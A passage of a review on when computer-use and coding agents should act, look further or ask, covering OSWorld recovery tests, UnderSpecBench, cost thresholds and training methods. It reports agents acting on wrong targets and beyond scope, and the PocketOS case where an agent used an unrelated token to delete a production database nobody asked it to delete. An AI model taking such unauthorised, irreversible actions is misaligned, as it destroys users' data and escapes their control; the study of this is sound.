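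The agent then had a limited number of steps to return to the earlier state. From wherever it ended up, the program replayed the rest of the original actions. Recovery counted only if the replay completed the task and the recovered screen matched the earlier screenshot almost exactly. The replay was needed because a screenshot can look right even when a hidden settings file has changed.

The table shows how often agents, after a short detour on OSWorld, returned to the earlier state without being told to. The last two columns come from a separate experiment on whole tasks, in which another model checked for errors and started a recovery phase of up to ten steps when it found one.

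| Agent | Returned within 2 steps | Returned with 10 steps allowed | Whole tasks solved, no recovery phase | Whole tasks solved, with recovery phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% | 54.9% | 51.6% |

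Surprisingly, the three agents best at recovery did worse with more steps. Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't fix the weakness, though the scoring rule probably explains part of the drop. If an agent undoes its mistake and then continues the task, it leaves the earlier screen, which the test counts as a failure. An agent with ten steps has more time to do this, so the 6.4% for Claude likely understates how often it undid its mistakes.

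When the team explicitly told agents to restore an earlier state and showed them a screenshot of it, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The general models (Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen) gained the most, while EvoCUA and UI-TARS, two models trained specifically for screen tasks, gained little. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back.

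The effect on whole tasks is small. The table shows differences of one to three points, from two runs per model, so chance could explain them. In a separate comparison with three runs, the best version of the recovery phase raised Qwen's success rate from 39.4% to 44.3%, which is more convincing.

A poor recovery can also create new errors. After one such recovery, a terminal window covered the screen, but the agent scrolled for "Times New Roman" as if the font menu were still open.

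On 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed, researchers reset the machine and replayed the recorded actions to a point before the error. Continuing from there solved more tasks than starting over, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. Developers can do this in a test environment, but not in a live online shop or someone else's inbox.

In these tests, Claude also couldn't ask the user for clarification, because Bang and colleagues used the standard OSWorld prompt, which forbids it. An agent that would otherwise have reported its mistake and asked what to do had to continue without help.

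### UnderSpecBench: how a vague target changes what agents do

The most detailed measurements of how vague instructions lead to wrong actions come from agents that work by typing commands. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of software and server maintenance task, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

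Each task comes in 32 wordings, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in three ways:

- how clearly they state the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely they identify the target, from a full name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects (four levels)
- how far the damage from a mistake could spread, from a contained development system to a shared or production system (two levels)

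The files, tools and correct action were the same across all 32 wordings, so differences in behaviour came from the wording. Each run took place in an isolated container, with some services simulated, and the agents could act without approval. A program compared the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent performed the intended action on the right object and did nothing more. Otherwise, the program recorded whether the agent had acted on a wrong target, gone beyond the necessary scope, or both.

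The precision of the target made the largest difference.

| | Target fully named | Target least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted (share of all runs) | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Safe success (share of runs with action) | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target (share of runs with action) | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Scope too broad (share of runs with action) | 31.4% | 87.0% |

When the target was vague, agents acted somewhat less often, but they guessed wrong so much more often that wrong-target actions rose from about 7% of all runs to about 45% (calculated by multiplying the rows). In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from the surroundings and acted on it without checking that it was the one the user meant.

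Guessing between two candidates would be right half the time, so 8.6% is very low. Some tasks may have had many candidates, and some agents may have acted on several at once, which would also help explain why the scope was so often too broad.

Vagueness about the action did less damage. Safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which agents acted, and wrong-target actions rose from 31.9% to 50.4%. If the target is unique, an agent can often work out what the user wants done with it.

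Agents acted about as often when the wording suggested a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it suggested a contained one (65.5%), although a mistake on a shared or production system could do wider damage. They also chose the wrong target about equally often. This is worrying, but only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same test system both times. A real production server might have more warning signs.

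The actual reach of a task did affect how often agents exceeded the necessary scope. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs on most kinds of system, but in 59.8% of runs for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where changing one setting can affect many services.

### How often the agents crossed a line, and how often they asked

The paper's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The next table uses all runs and separates the model from the software that passes its commands to the computer and determines which tools the model has.

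| Model and software | Acted | Safe success | Any violation | Wrong target | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 13.1% | 44.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 31.8% | 1.7% |

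DeepSeek nearly always acted, so it had both the most safe successes and the most wrong targets. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

Haiku often asked for clarification in both Codex and OpenCode, and DeepSeek almost never did. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, which is made by the same company, as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex makes asking easier, perhaps through a dedicated tool for questions, and recommend choosing software with such a tool.

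The figures don't show that the extra questions prevented mistakes. In Codex, the model crossed a boundary about as often as in OpenCode and acted on the wrong target slightly more often. Safe successes were almost ten points lower in Codex, and runs in which the model only planned or reported a trial run fell from 25.7% to 18.6%. The questions seem to have replaced correct actions and stops without a question more than they replaced wrong actions. Because a question ended the run, the benchmark can't measure how much the user's answer would have helped.

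Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but vagueness about the action had a less regular effect. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, then in 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% as the wording got vaguer. Ji and colleagues argue that a missing target gives the agent an easy question to ask, such as which of four branches to delete, whereas a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about. When the wording suggested that a mistake could spread further, the same agent asked in 47.1% of runs, up from 42.0%.

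A language model sorted the runs in which the agent took no action into questions, refusals and other stops. A human checker agreed with 85 of 100 labels, so the asking rates are reasonably reliable.

### PocketOS: a deletion nobody requested

Ji and colleagues cite the loss of PocketOS's database in April 2026 as an example of an underspecified instruction, but the first-hand accounts describe something rather different.

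In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes what happened at PocketOS, the company he founded to make software for car rental companies. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found mismatched login credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command. The volume held the live customer database and its backups. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

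When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "you never asked me to delete anything". A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but Abdelwahab, giving Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

The agent got its target wrong, but it had also decided on its own to delete a volume. It should have reported that the credentials didn't match instead of asking which volume to delete, because the user didn't want to delete any.

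Railway also restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive had stepped in, according to both Crane and the chief executive, who are quoted in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Crane's widely shared post, which describes three months of lost bookings, predates the recovery. But the recovery came too late for the Saturday when customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them.

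A case from July 2026 is closer to a simple mix-up of targets. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### From commands to screens

UnderSpecBench's percentages don't transfer to agents that click. A command such as "delete everything that matches this pattern" can affect hundreds of objects, while most clicks affect one control. "Select all" can have a similar effect, though, as Operator's bulk label removals suggest. Screen agents also make mistakes that command-line agents avoid, such as misreading an icon or clicking a few pixels off. Two of the three models in UnderSpecBench are also their makers' small models.

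The underlying problem carries over, because "the old one" leaves out the same information whether the agent types a command or clicks a link. In the Gitea tests by Yuan and colleagues, grounding models also chose among copies of a control apparently regardless of what each copy did.

Possible damage can have a weak effect on agents working on screens, too. *Just Do It!?* (2025) found that agents facing a harmful task often reasoned about where to click or which keyboard shortcut to use, but not about whether to act at all. Some recognised a risk and went ahead anyway. One wrote that a command would set insecure file permissions, recommended a safer setting, and then ran the insecure command.

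Screens do offer more protection than commands. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper without measurements, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that applications often have confirmation dialogs and an undo function, while many destructive commands take effect immediately. Railway, for example, gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but the same deletion by command was immediate until Railway changed this after the PocketOS incident.

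However, designers built these protections for people. The same position paper warns that an agent may treat "Confirm Delete" like "Next", in which case the dialog only adds a click. An undo period still helps if someone notices the mistake in time, but users have little reason to check when the agent reports the task as complete.

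## The choice between acting, looking further and asking

Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how serious a mistake would be and how much a question would bother the user.

### Comparing expected costs

Let p be the probability that the agent's best candidate does what the user wants, C the loss if it doesn't, and q the cost of a question that settles the matter. Acting costs (1 − p)C on average and asking costs q, so the agent should ask when

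(1 − p)C > q.

The agent should act only when p exceeds 1 − q/C. If several controls lead to the same outcome, p is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose the user says "click Delete", the agent puts the probability p that they mean the "bug" label at 0.6, and asking a question carries a penalty of 2. If the site can restore deleted labels, the penalty for a mistake might be 3. The expected penalty for acting is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the agent should click. If the deletion is permanent and hundreds of issues use the label, the penalty for a mistake might be 100. The expected penalty for acting is then 40, so the agent should ask. It should act without asking only if p is above 0.98, compared with one third for the reversible deletion.

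Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to software that offers help. His example is LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask, or fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wanted the service and another for when they didn't. Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the highest line at any point marks the best choice. The best choice changes at two thresholds, so LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the upper one.

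The formula (1 − p)C > q follows from the upper threshold in Horvitz's paper if a correct action causes no loss, a wrong one causes a loss of C, and a question always causes a loss of q, though the paper doesn't state the formula itself. Horvitz also let the losses change with the situation. An unwanted window causes a greater loss when the user is concentrating on something else, and failing to help causes a greater loss when they are in a hurry.

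He also recommended "doing less" when unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. An agent could similarly open the labels page and leave the final click to the user.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives thresholds for robots from a table of losses. Executing an ambiguous instruction has a loss of 5, asking about a clear one has a loss of 1, and asking about an ambiguous one has no loss. If only needless questions count as a loss, the agent should act when p exceeds C/(C + q), which is 5/6 with these values. Under this rule, the threshold for the irreversible deletion is still about 0.98, but the threshold for the reversible one rises from 0.33 to 0.60. That equals p in the example, so acting and asking have the same expected loss. When mistakes do little harm, the choice therefore depends on whether useful questions also count as a loss.

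People also respond to uncertainty and to the stakes. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act in short scenarios. In one, a friend wanted a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In a higher-stakes scenario, the risk was breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Across scenarios, a second possible meaning raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and a third did not raise it further. Higher stakes also made people more inclined to ask, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because the scenarios were hypothetical.

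### Looking before asking

The agent can also look further, for instance by hovering over a link, scrolling or opening a harmless menu. In their position paper, Wang and colleagues recommend such low-effort checks before any consequential action. Suppose a look adds a loss of 0.5 and resolves the ambiguity with probability s. If it fails, p stays at 0.6 and the agent either acts or asks, whichever has the lower expected loss.

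| | Mistake costs 3 | Mistake costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.2 | 40 |
| Ask at once | 2 | 2 |
| Look first, s = 1/2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Look first, s = 1/5 | 1.46 | 2.1 |

For the irreversible deletion, looking first is better than asking at once if it works half the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5), but not if it works one time in five (0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.1). The two options are equal if looking works one time in four. For the reversible deletion, a look that works half the time is slightly better than clicking straight away.

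Whether looking further helps depends on where the missing information is. If the agent can't find the Delete link, scrolling may well reveal it. If three Delete links are already in view, hovering over them only confirms that they delete three different labels. The page's history might show that the user created the "duplicate" label five minutes ago, which would help, but the agent can't find a preference on the screen if it exists only in the user's head.

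Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied a similar choice with a simulated robot arm that drops objects because its grip is weak, the object is heavy or the surface is slippery. Classifiers working from camera images identified the cause at most about 55% of the time, while one using the robot's force measurements was right 99% of the time. A robot that asked a person about these failures would often be asking for information it had already recorded.

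They then used the measured accuracy of six open vision-language models to work out which policy gave each model the lowest penalty. A wrong repair carried a penalty of 10, a question 3, and reading the force data as text 0.5. With these penalties, asking was usually still better than reading the data, because even the models that could use the data diagnosed only about half the failures correctly. When the penalty for a question rose to 6 or more, reading the data became the best choice for four of the six models. A screen agent has the same problem if it opens the right menu but misreads its contents.

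### Poor answers and absent users

The basic rule assumes that asking a question always resolves the uncertainty. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, the person's answer was right 80% of the time, vague 15% and wrong 5%. With perfect answers, the robot should have asked whenever its diagnosis was less than 70% likely to be right. With the simulated answers, it should have asked only when that likelihood was below 59%.

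The same answer rates also change the calculation for the irreversible deletion. If the agent falls back on its best guess after a vague reply, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 13. That is still much lower than the 40 from acting on the best guess straight away, but most of it now comes from poor answers, and the agent would do better to ask again after a vague reply. The confidence threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.98 to about 0.92.

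This calculation assumes that the agent obeys every clear reply. *CAPTURE* (2026), which analyses questions with unreliable answers, notes that an agent can do better by combining the reply with what it already knew. An agent that was 95% sure the user meant "bug" but gets the reply "question" should probably check before deleting anything.

The agent may also misunderstand a correct answer. The final accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 79% to 54% when the simulated person described what happened, for instance that the object kept sliding out of the fingers, instead of naming the cause in the words of the robot's list. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) warn in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that questions people find hard to answer lead to wrong or uncertain replies and further rounds of questions.

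Suppose the user has gone home and the delay raises the loss from asking to 50. The loss from acting is 40, so the formula now favours deleting the label, only because nobody is there to answer. But the agent can also leave the label alone, finish the rest of the task and report what remains. If keeping an unwanted label overnight carries a loss of 5, this is the best choice. The agent should therefore consider Horvitz's option of doing nothing even when the user has given a direct command.

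### Unreliable probabilities

The stakes determine how accurate p needs to be. For the reversible deletion, the agent should act at any p above one third, so a rough estimate is enough. For the irreversible one, the decision can depend on the difference between 0.97 and 0.99, and existing confidence estimates are far less precise than that. An agent that reports 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time would act and lose 10 on average, when asking would lose only 2.

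The models in Pathak and Krishna's study would be bad at deciding when to ask. Qwen gave a confidence of 50 for every dropped object, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. The models also did not respond sensibly as the penalty for asking rose from 1 to 10. Three asked every time at every penalty level, while Llama asked in only 19–29% of cases. These models are small, with at most 16 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend using measured accuracy and stated penalties, instead of the model's confidence, to decide when to ask.

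Derner's system combines ten sampled answers with the model's ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk, converts them into calibrated probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. On household instructions, its average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57–0.83 for three simpler approaches, one of which gave the model the loss values and let it choose. The system used eleven model calls per decision instead of one. On two new kinds of robot task, its loss was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher.

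The sampled answers alone were not enough. All ten answers often agreed, and every instruction for which they did got the same probability. For two of the six model configurations, that probability was below the threshold for acting, and the robot never carried out a clear instruction.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the language model makes the estimates itself. It assigns probabilities to what the user might want, generates possible answers to each question, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In a guessing game with animals worth 1 point and medical diagnoses worth 10, this method scored 5.01 when the penalty was 0.05 per question. The best simple strategy, always asking five questions, scored 3.65. But when the penalty was 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The method could have chosen not to ask,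 so the model must have overestimated how much its questions would help.

### Unequal losses and tired users

A single value of C is also too simple when some wrong clicks do more harm than others. Suppose the user wants to delete a label and means "bug" with probability 0.6 and "question" with probability 0.3. Wrongly deleting "bug" has a loss of 100, but wrongly deleting "question" has a loss of only 3 because nobody uses it. The expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40 for clicking "bug" and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for clicking "question". Asking has a loss of 2, so it is slightly better than clicking either label. The agent therefore has to calculate the expected loss for each candidate, because the most likely one may be the most dangerous to click.

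q isn't constant either. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplified measure of the user's effort. The tenth question in an hour is probably more annoying than the first. If q rises from 2 to 10, the threshold for the irreversible deletion falls from 0.98 to 0.90.

Users also differ in whether they want to be asked. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *HumanAgencyBench* that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. LookOut let users set the costs or the two thresholds.

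### When to ask

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for describing what agents can do, distinguishes two ways of asking. An agent told to "book a flight" can ask about the route, time, airline and ticket class before it starts. It can also begin work and ask only when the need arises, for example when the chosen airline's website is down.

An early question interrupts the user while they are still thinking about the task and before any work depends on the answer, but it may be unnecessary. An agent that asks which label to delete before opening the page may then find only one. Suppose each question counts as a loss of 2 and several labels turn up half the time. Waiting then gives an average loss of 0.5 × 2 = 1 from questions, compared with 2 for asking first, so waiting is better if redone work adds less than 1. A later question can also name the actual choices,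 "bug", "question" and "duplicate".

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how delaying clarification affects an agent's success. They removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The table covers two of their three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). It shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means that the desired result was unclear, and "input" means that the source of the data was missing.

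| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal late was almost useless because the earlier actions had already gone in the wrong direction. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the table doesn't support that for SWE-Bench Pro, where even answers 90% of the way through helped. Each row covers only 18 to 28 pairings of a task and a model, so small differences mean little.

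On the third benchmark, a set of office tasks, models that could decide for themselves whether and when to ask for clarification often asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

None of these experiments isolates irreversible steps, which an agent has to ask about before taking them. On the settings page, that step is confirming the deletion in the dialog. The agent could click a Delete link to look further, read the dialog, and then ask. This is safe only if the agent knows the dialog will appear, because on another site the same click might delete the label immediately.

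### A fixed budget of questions

Robotics researchers sometimes give a robot an allowance of questions instead of penalising every question. *PACT* (2026) gives a household robot a daily allowance and includes in its prompt the number of questions it has already asked. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains agents with an allowance equal to the minimum number of questions a task requires, or one, two or four more, and penalises only questions beyond the allowance.

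Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, studied when a robot should use a limited number of calls to an expert. Their simulated robot crosses a grid with obstacles or traps. In training, it learns how much its final score tends to vary from each position. After training, it calls the expert from positions where that variation is high. Unlike a real user, the expert is always right.

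One study compared a robot trained without an expert with a robot penalised for each call to an expert during training. Where the robots could see only nearby squares, the one trained without an expert did better with a budget of three to eight calls. On a map with a risky shortcut, the penalised robot did better because it had learned to take the shortcut and rely on help there, while the other went the long way round. An agent that considers asking only once it is in trouble may likewise miss a better plan that depends on help.

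Ideally, an agent with a question budget would ask at the steps with the largest (1 − p)C, but it meets those steps one at a time. It may use its last question at a step with an expected loss of 10 and then reach the irreversible deletion, where the expected loss from guessing is 40. A strict limit would force it to guess there, even though the loss from asking is only 2. Developers can avoid this by exempting irreversible actions from the budget or by letting the agent stop.

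### Actions that always need confirmation

The opposite approach requires confirmation for certain actions, however sure the agent is. *PhoneHarness* (2026) divides its safety tests for phone agents into tasks the agent may complete directly, tasks it must confirm first, and tasks it must never do automatically. *CORA* (2026) gives a supervising model a list of taps to block, including the final confirmation of a payment or an irreversible deletion. Scrolling, opening apps and typing search terms are usually allowed.

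Such a rule needs no estimate of p. When the loss is 100, the rule gives up very little, because the threshold was already 0.98 and few agents can reliably tell 0.98 from 0.95. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of software tools into five classes by how reversible they are. They count an action as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent has permission to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work. One author reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance and reached the same class as the draft list for only 75.

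They also applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent would have had to request approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A much simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or changes data, would have required 1,895 requests, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of requests. If each request counts as a loss of 2, the requests add up to a loss of about 3.1 per run. They would have to prevent a loss of 100 in roughly one run in 32 to be worthwhile.

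An agent following a fixed rule may also ask for confirmation that the user has already given, for instance by writing "delete the 'bug' label, I'm sure". *Designing for Doubt* describes the trade-off for a separate model that checks whether the user has authorised an action. Making the check stricter lets fewer unauthorised actions through but rejects more legitimate ones.

A list also doesn't help with actions its authors left off, such as putting a meeting in the wrong calendar. Developers can combine the two approaches by requiring confirmation for a short list of irreversible steps and comparing expected losses for everything else, where a rough estimate of p is more often good enough.

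## Training agents to ask

Developers can use the cost rule to work out when an agent should ask, but an agent that saw no questions in training will seldom ask one. To get an agent to ask, developers first need to give it an ask action, which sends the user a question instead of operating the screen. They then have to change the training so that the agent uses this action at the right moments.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

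*UI-Mate* (2026) describes an open-weight computer-use agent trained in a typical way. The model first learns to reproduce each response in a set of filtered recordings, given the instruction, the earlier steps and the current screenshot. It then works in live test environments and earns a reward for completing tasks.

Agents learn from the recordings to click rather than ask, because the person or program that made each recording went ahead and clicked. If the task says "click Delete" on the page with three labels, the recording shows a click on one of the links. Training discourages asking a question at that step, as it does a wrong click, because both depart from the recording. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, calls such data "success-biased", because it mostly shows correct actions in correct states and rarely shows an agent recognising that something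 is wrong.

Cleaning the data can add to the problem. When a practice run fails because the instruction was ambiguous, vivo's system sends the instruction back for rewriting. It also checks that the written reasoning before each recorded action leaves only one reasonable action, and regenerates the reasoning until it does. If the screen shows three Delete links, a plan to "click Delete" should fail that check, but "click the Delete link beside 'bug'" would pass even if nothing in the instruction pointed to "bug". A model trained on such text could learn to hide its guesses.

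The effect of a completion reward depends on whether anyone answers the agent's questions. Suppose the three labels are equally likely. In a test environment without a user, a question uses up a step and changes nothing, while a guess succeeds one time in three. Some environments include a simulated user, a language model that knows the full request and answers the agent's questions. There, an agent that asks nearly always succeeds, so it earns more reward on average than one that guesses. But an agent that also asks three pointless questions earns the same reward. The completion reward therefore does nothing to prevent over-asking, which means asking when the instruction, the screen or the history already gives the answer.

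Charging for extra steps would discourage pointless questions, but it can discourage useful ones too. In vivo's reinforcement learning, a judging model scores each run as

R = ½ · (N_done / N_nec) + ½ · (N_nec / T)

where N_nec is the number of sub-goals the task requires, N_done is how many the agent reached, and T is the number of steps it took. Suppose deleting a label takes five sub-goals of one step each, and the last is clicking the right link. An agent that asks and then succeeds needs six steps and scores 0.92. An agent that guesses scores 1 if it is right and 0.90 if it is wrong, which averages 0.93 with three equally likely labels. Guessing therefore wins by a hair, unless the judge counts the question as a necessary sub-goal. The judge also rates every single step as necessary, useless or harmful, which gives it another way to credit a good question.

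### Deleting a detail from a recording

The most direct way to teach agents to ask is to add questions to the recordings they train on. *Navi-plus* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with two existing collections, AndroidControl for phones and Mind2Web for websites. One model described what each recorded step did. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, picked out steps that depend on a user's choice, such as selecting a delivery method, rather than steps every user would need, such as closing a window. It then rewrote the task without that choice and wrote a question and an answer to restore it. The new recording includes an ask action at the step where the agent needs the missing detail.

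The team fine-tuned two models on this data and scored them against recordings with fixed screenshots. If the recording has the question at step 4 but the agent asks at step 2, the scoring program counts a false alarm and also marks step 2 as failed because the agent didn't click. But asking before the detail is needed may be sensible, so the team ran a second pass, which inserts the question and answer where the agent asked and has the model predict the following actions again.

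| | SpiritSight-Agent-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, full instruction | 24.2% | 10.0% |
| Task success, one detail deleted | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| Task success with asking, one pass | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Task success with asking, second pass added | 23.1% | 10.6% |
| Precision of questions, one pass → two | 0.463 → 0.935 | 0.574 → 0.947 |
| F1 of questions, one pass → two | 0.454 → 0.603 | 0.487 → 0.585 |

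Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models have "perfectly acquired" the ability to ask. The figures don't support that. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were appropriate. F1 combines it with recall, the share of needed questions that the agent asked. Solving for recall gives

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1),

which is 0.45 for SpiritSight and 0.42 for Qwen. By this measure, both models missed more than half of the questions they should have asked.

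The true share of tasks in which each model asked may be higher, because recall is the same with one pass as with two. The second pass evidently removes early questions from the count of false alarms without adding them to the hits. For SpiritSight, the removed questions amount to almost half the number of questions needed. If each came from a different task, and the model asked nothing later in that task, SpiritSight asked in up to 93% of tasks. If they were mostly repeats, the figure stays near 45%. For Qwen the range is 42% to 71%, so even at the upper end, there were more than a quarter of the missing details that it never asked about.

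The recovery in task success also needs careful interpretation because it counts only operating steps, not questions. After the point where the question belongs, Qwen's steps were right 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% when it had the full instruction. A recovery this complete is hard to explain if Qwen received answers only when it asked. More likely, the recorded history supplies the answer at that point whether or not Qwen asked. The 23.1% would then show how much the answer helps an agent that has it, but not how often an agent on a real phone would get it.

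Every task in the asking test also lacks exactly one detail, so a model that had only learned to ask one question per task would do well. The test can't measure how often a model would ask a question when the instruction was already complete.

In *MAI-UI Technical Report*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) also leave critical information out of tasks, but they use a simulated user instead of a fixed answer. When a practice run reaches a step that needs the missing detail, the agent issues an ask action, and the simulated user replies with a clarification, a correction or a refusal. The run then continues with the reply in its history. The team mixed these runs into the supervised training. The later reinforcement learning rewards only task completion and penalizes repeated actions.

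The largest MAI-UI model succeeded in 51.1% of the 45 tasks in the phone benchmark MobileWorld that require talking to the user. Qwen3-VL-235B, a model of the same size from the family that MAI-UI builds on, succeeded in 4.4%, and the best earlier single-model agent in 32.4%. Success also rose on tasks that need no questions, from 12.8% to 39.7%, so not all of the gain comes from asking. GPT-5, paired with a separate grounding model, reached 62.2% on the tasks that require talking to the user, so a strong general model may need less special training.

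### Sorting situations before acting

In Navi-plus, the model has to infer from examples which steps call for a question. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes that judgement explicit. Its agent first classifies each screen as normal or as one of four untrustworthy types: several plausible choices, missing information, an abnormal screen such as a pop-up or lost connection, or a sensitive action such as granting access to the user's location. The agent must act if the screen is normal and ask if it is untrustworthy. Once the user has answered, it must act on that step without asking again.

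The training data consists of 622 labelled screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and websites, about 60% of them untrustworthy. Each screenshot yields two training examples. In the first, the model sees the instruction and the screen, and gives the type and, if needed, a question. In the second, it also sees the question and the user's answer, and gives the type and the action. The smaller model did much better when each pair was kept together, getting 57.2% of actions right, compared with 41.2% when the examples were shuffled and 30.5% when it learned all of one kind before the other.

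The next stage is reinforcement learning. Half of the reward requires both the right type and a question that matches the reference, and the other half depends on the action. The table shows the percentage of correct actions before and after the full training.

| Situation | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before | After | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several choices | 2.4 | 46.4 | 9.5 | 47.6 |
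| Missing information | 0.0 | 71.4 | 14.3 | 73.2 |
| Abnormal screen | 0.0 | 79.6 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| Sensitive action | 44.4 | 81.5 | 77.8 | 94.1 |
| Normal | 37.8 | 48.2 | 61.0 | 70.1 |

The percentages imply a test set of 187 screenshots, only 14 of which lack information, too few for that row to be reliable. The reported totals after reinforcement learning are 65.4% and 73.8%, but the rows work out to about 58% and 70%. Supervised training alone reached 57.2% and 69.0%, so going by the rows, reinforcement learning seems to have added about one point, with nearly all the improvement coming from the labelled examples.

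Screens with several plausible choices are the closest match to the example of three Delete links, and even the trained agents acted correctly in less than half of those cases. Some failures must come from misclassifying the screen, since an agent that mistakes an ambiguous screen for a normal one never asks. After supervised training, the smaller model identified the right type for 80.2% of screens and the larger one for 74.9%. Other failures may happen after the user answers, because grounding models often miss a target that the user identifies by its position.

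Treating all untrustworthy screens alike also makes the agent ask some unnecessary questions. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the agent asks about an abnormal screen and the user tells it to click "CLOSE", which a capable agent could have worked out. The ban on a second question prevents endless loops, but it forces the agent to guess after a vague reply such as "the old one".

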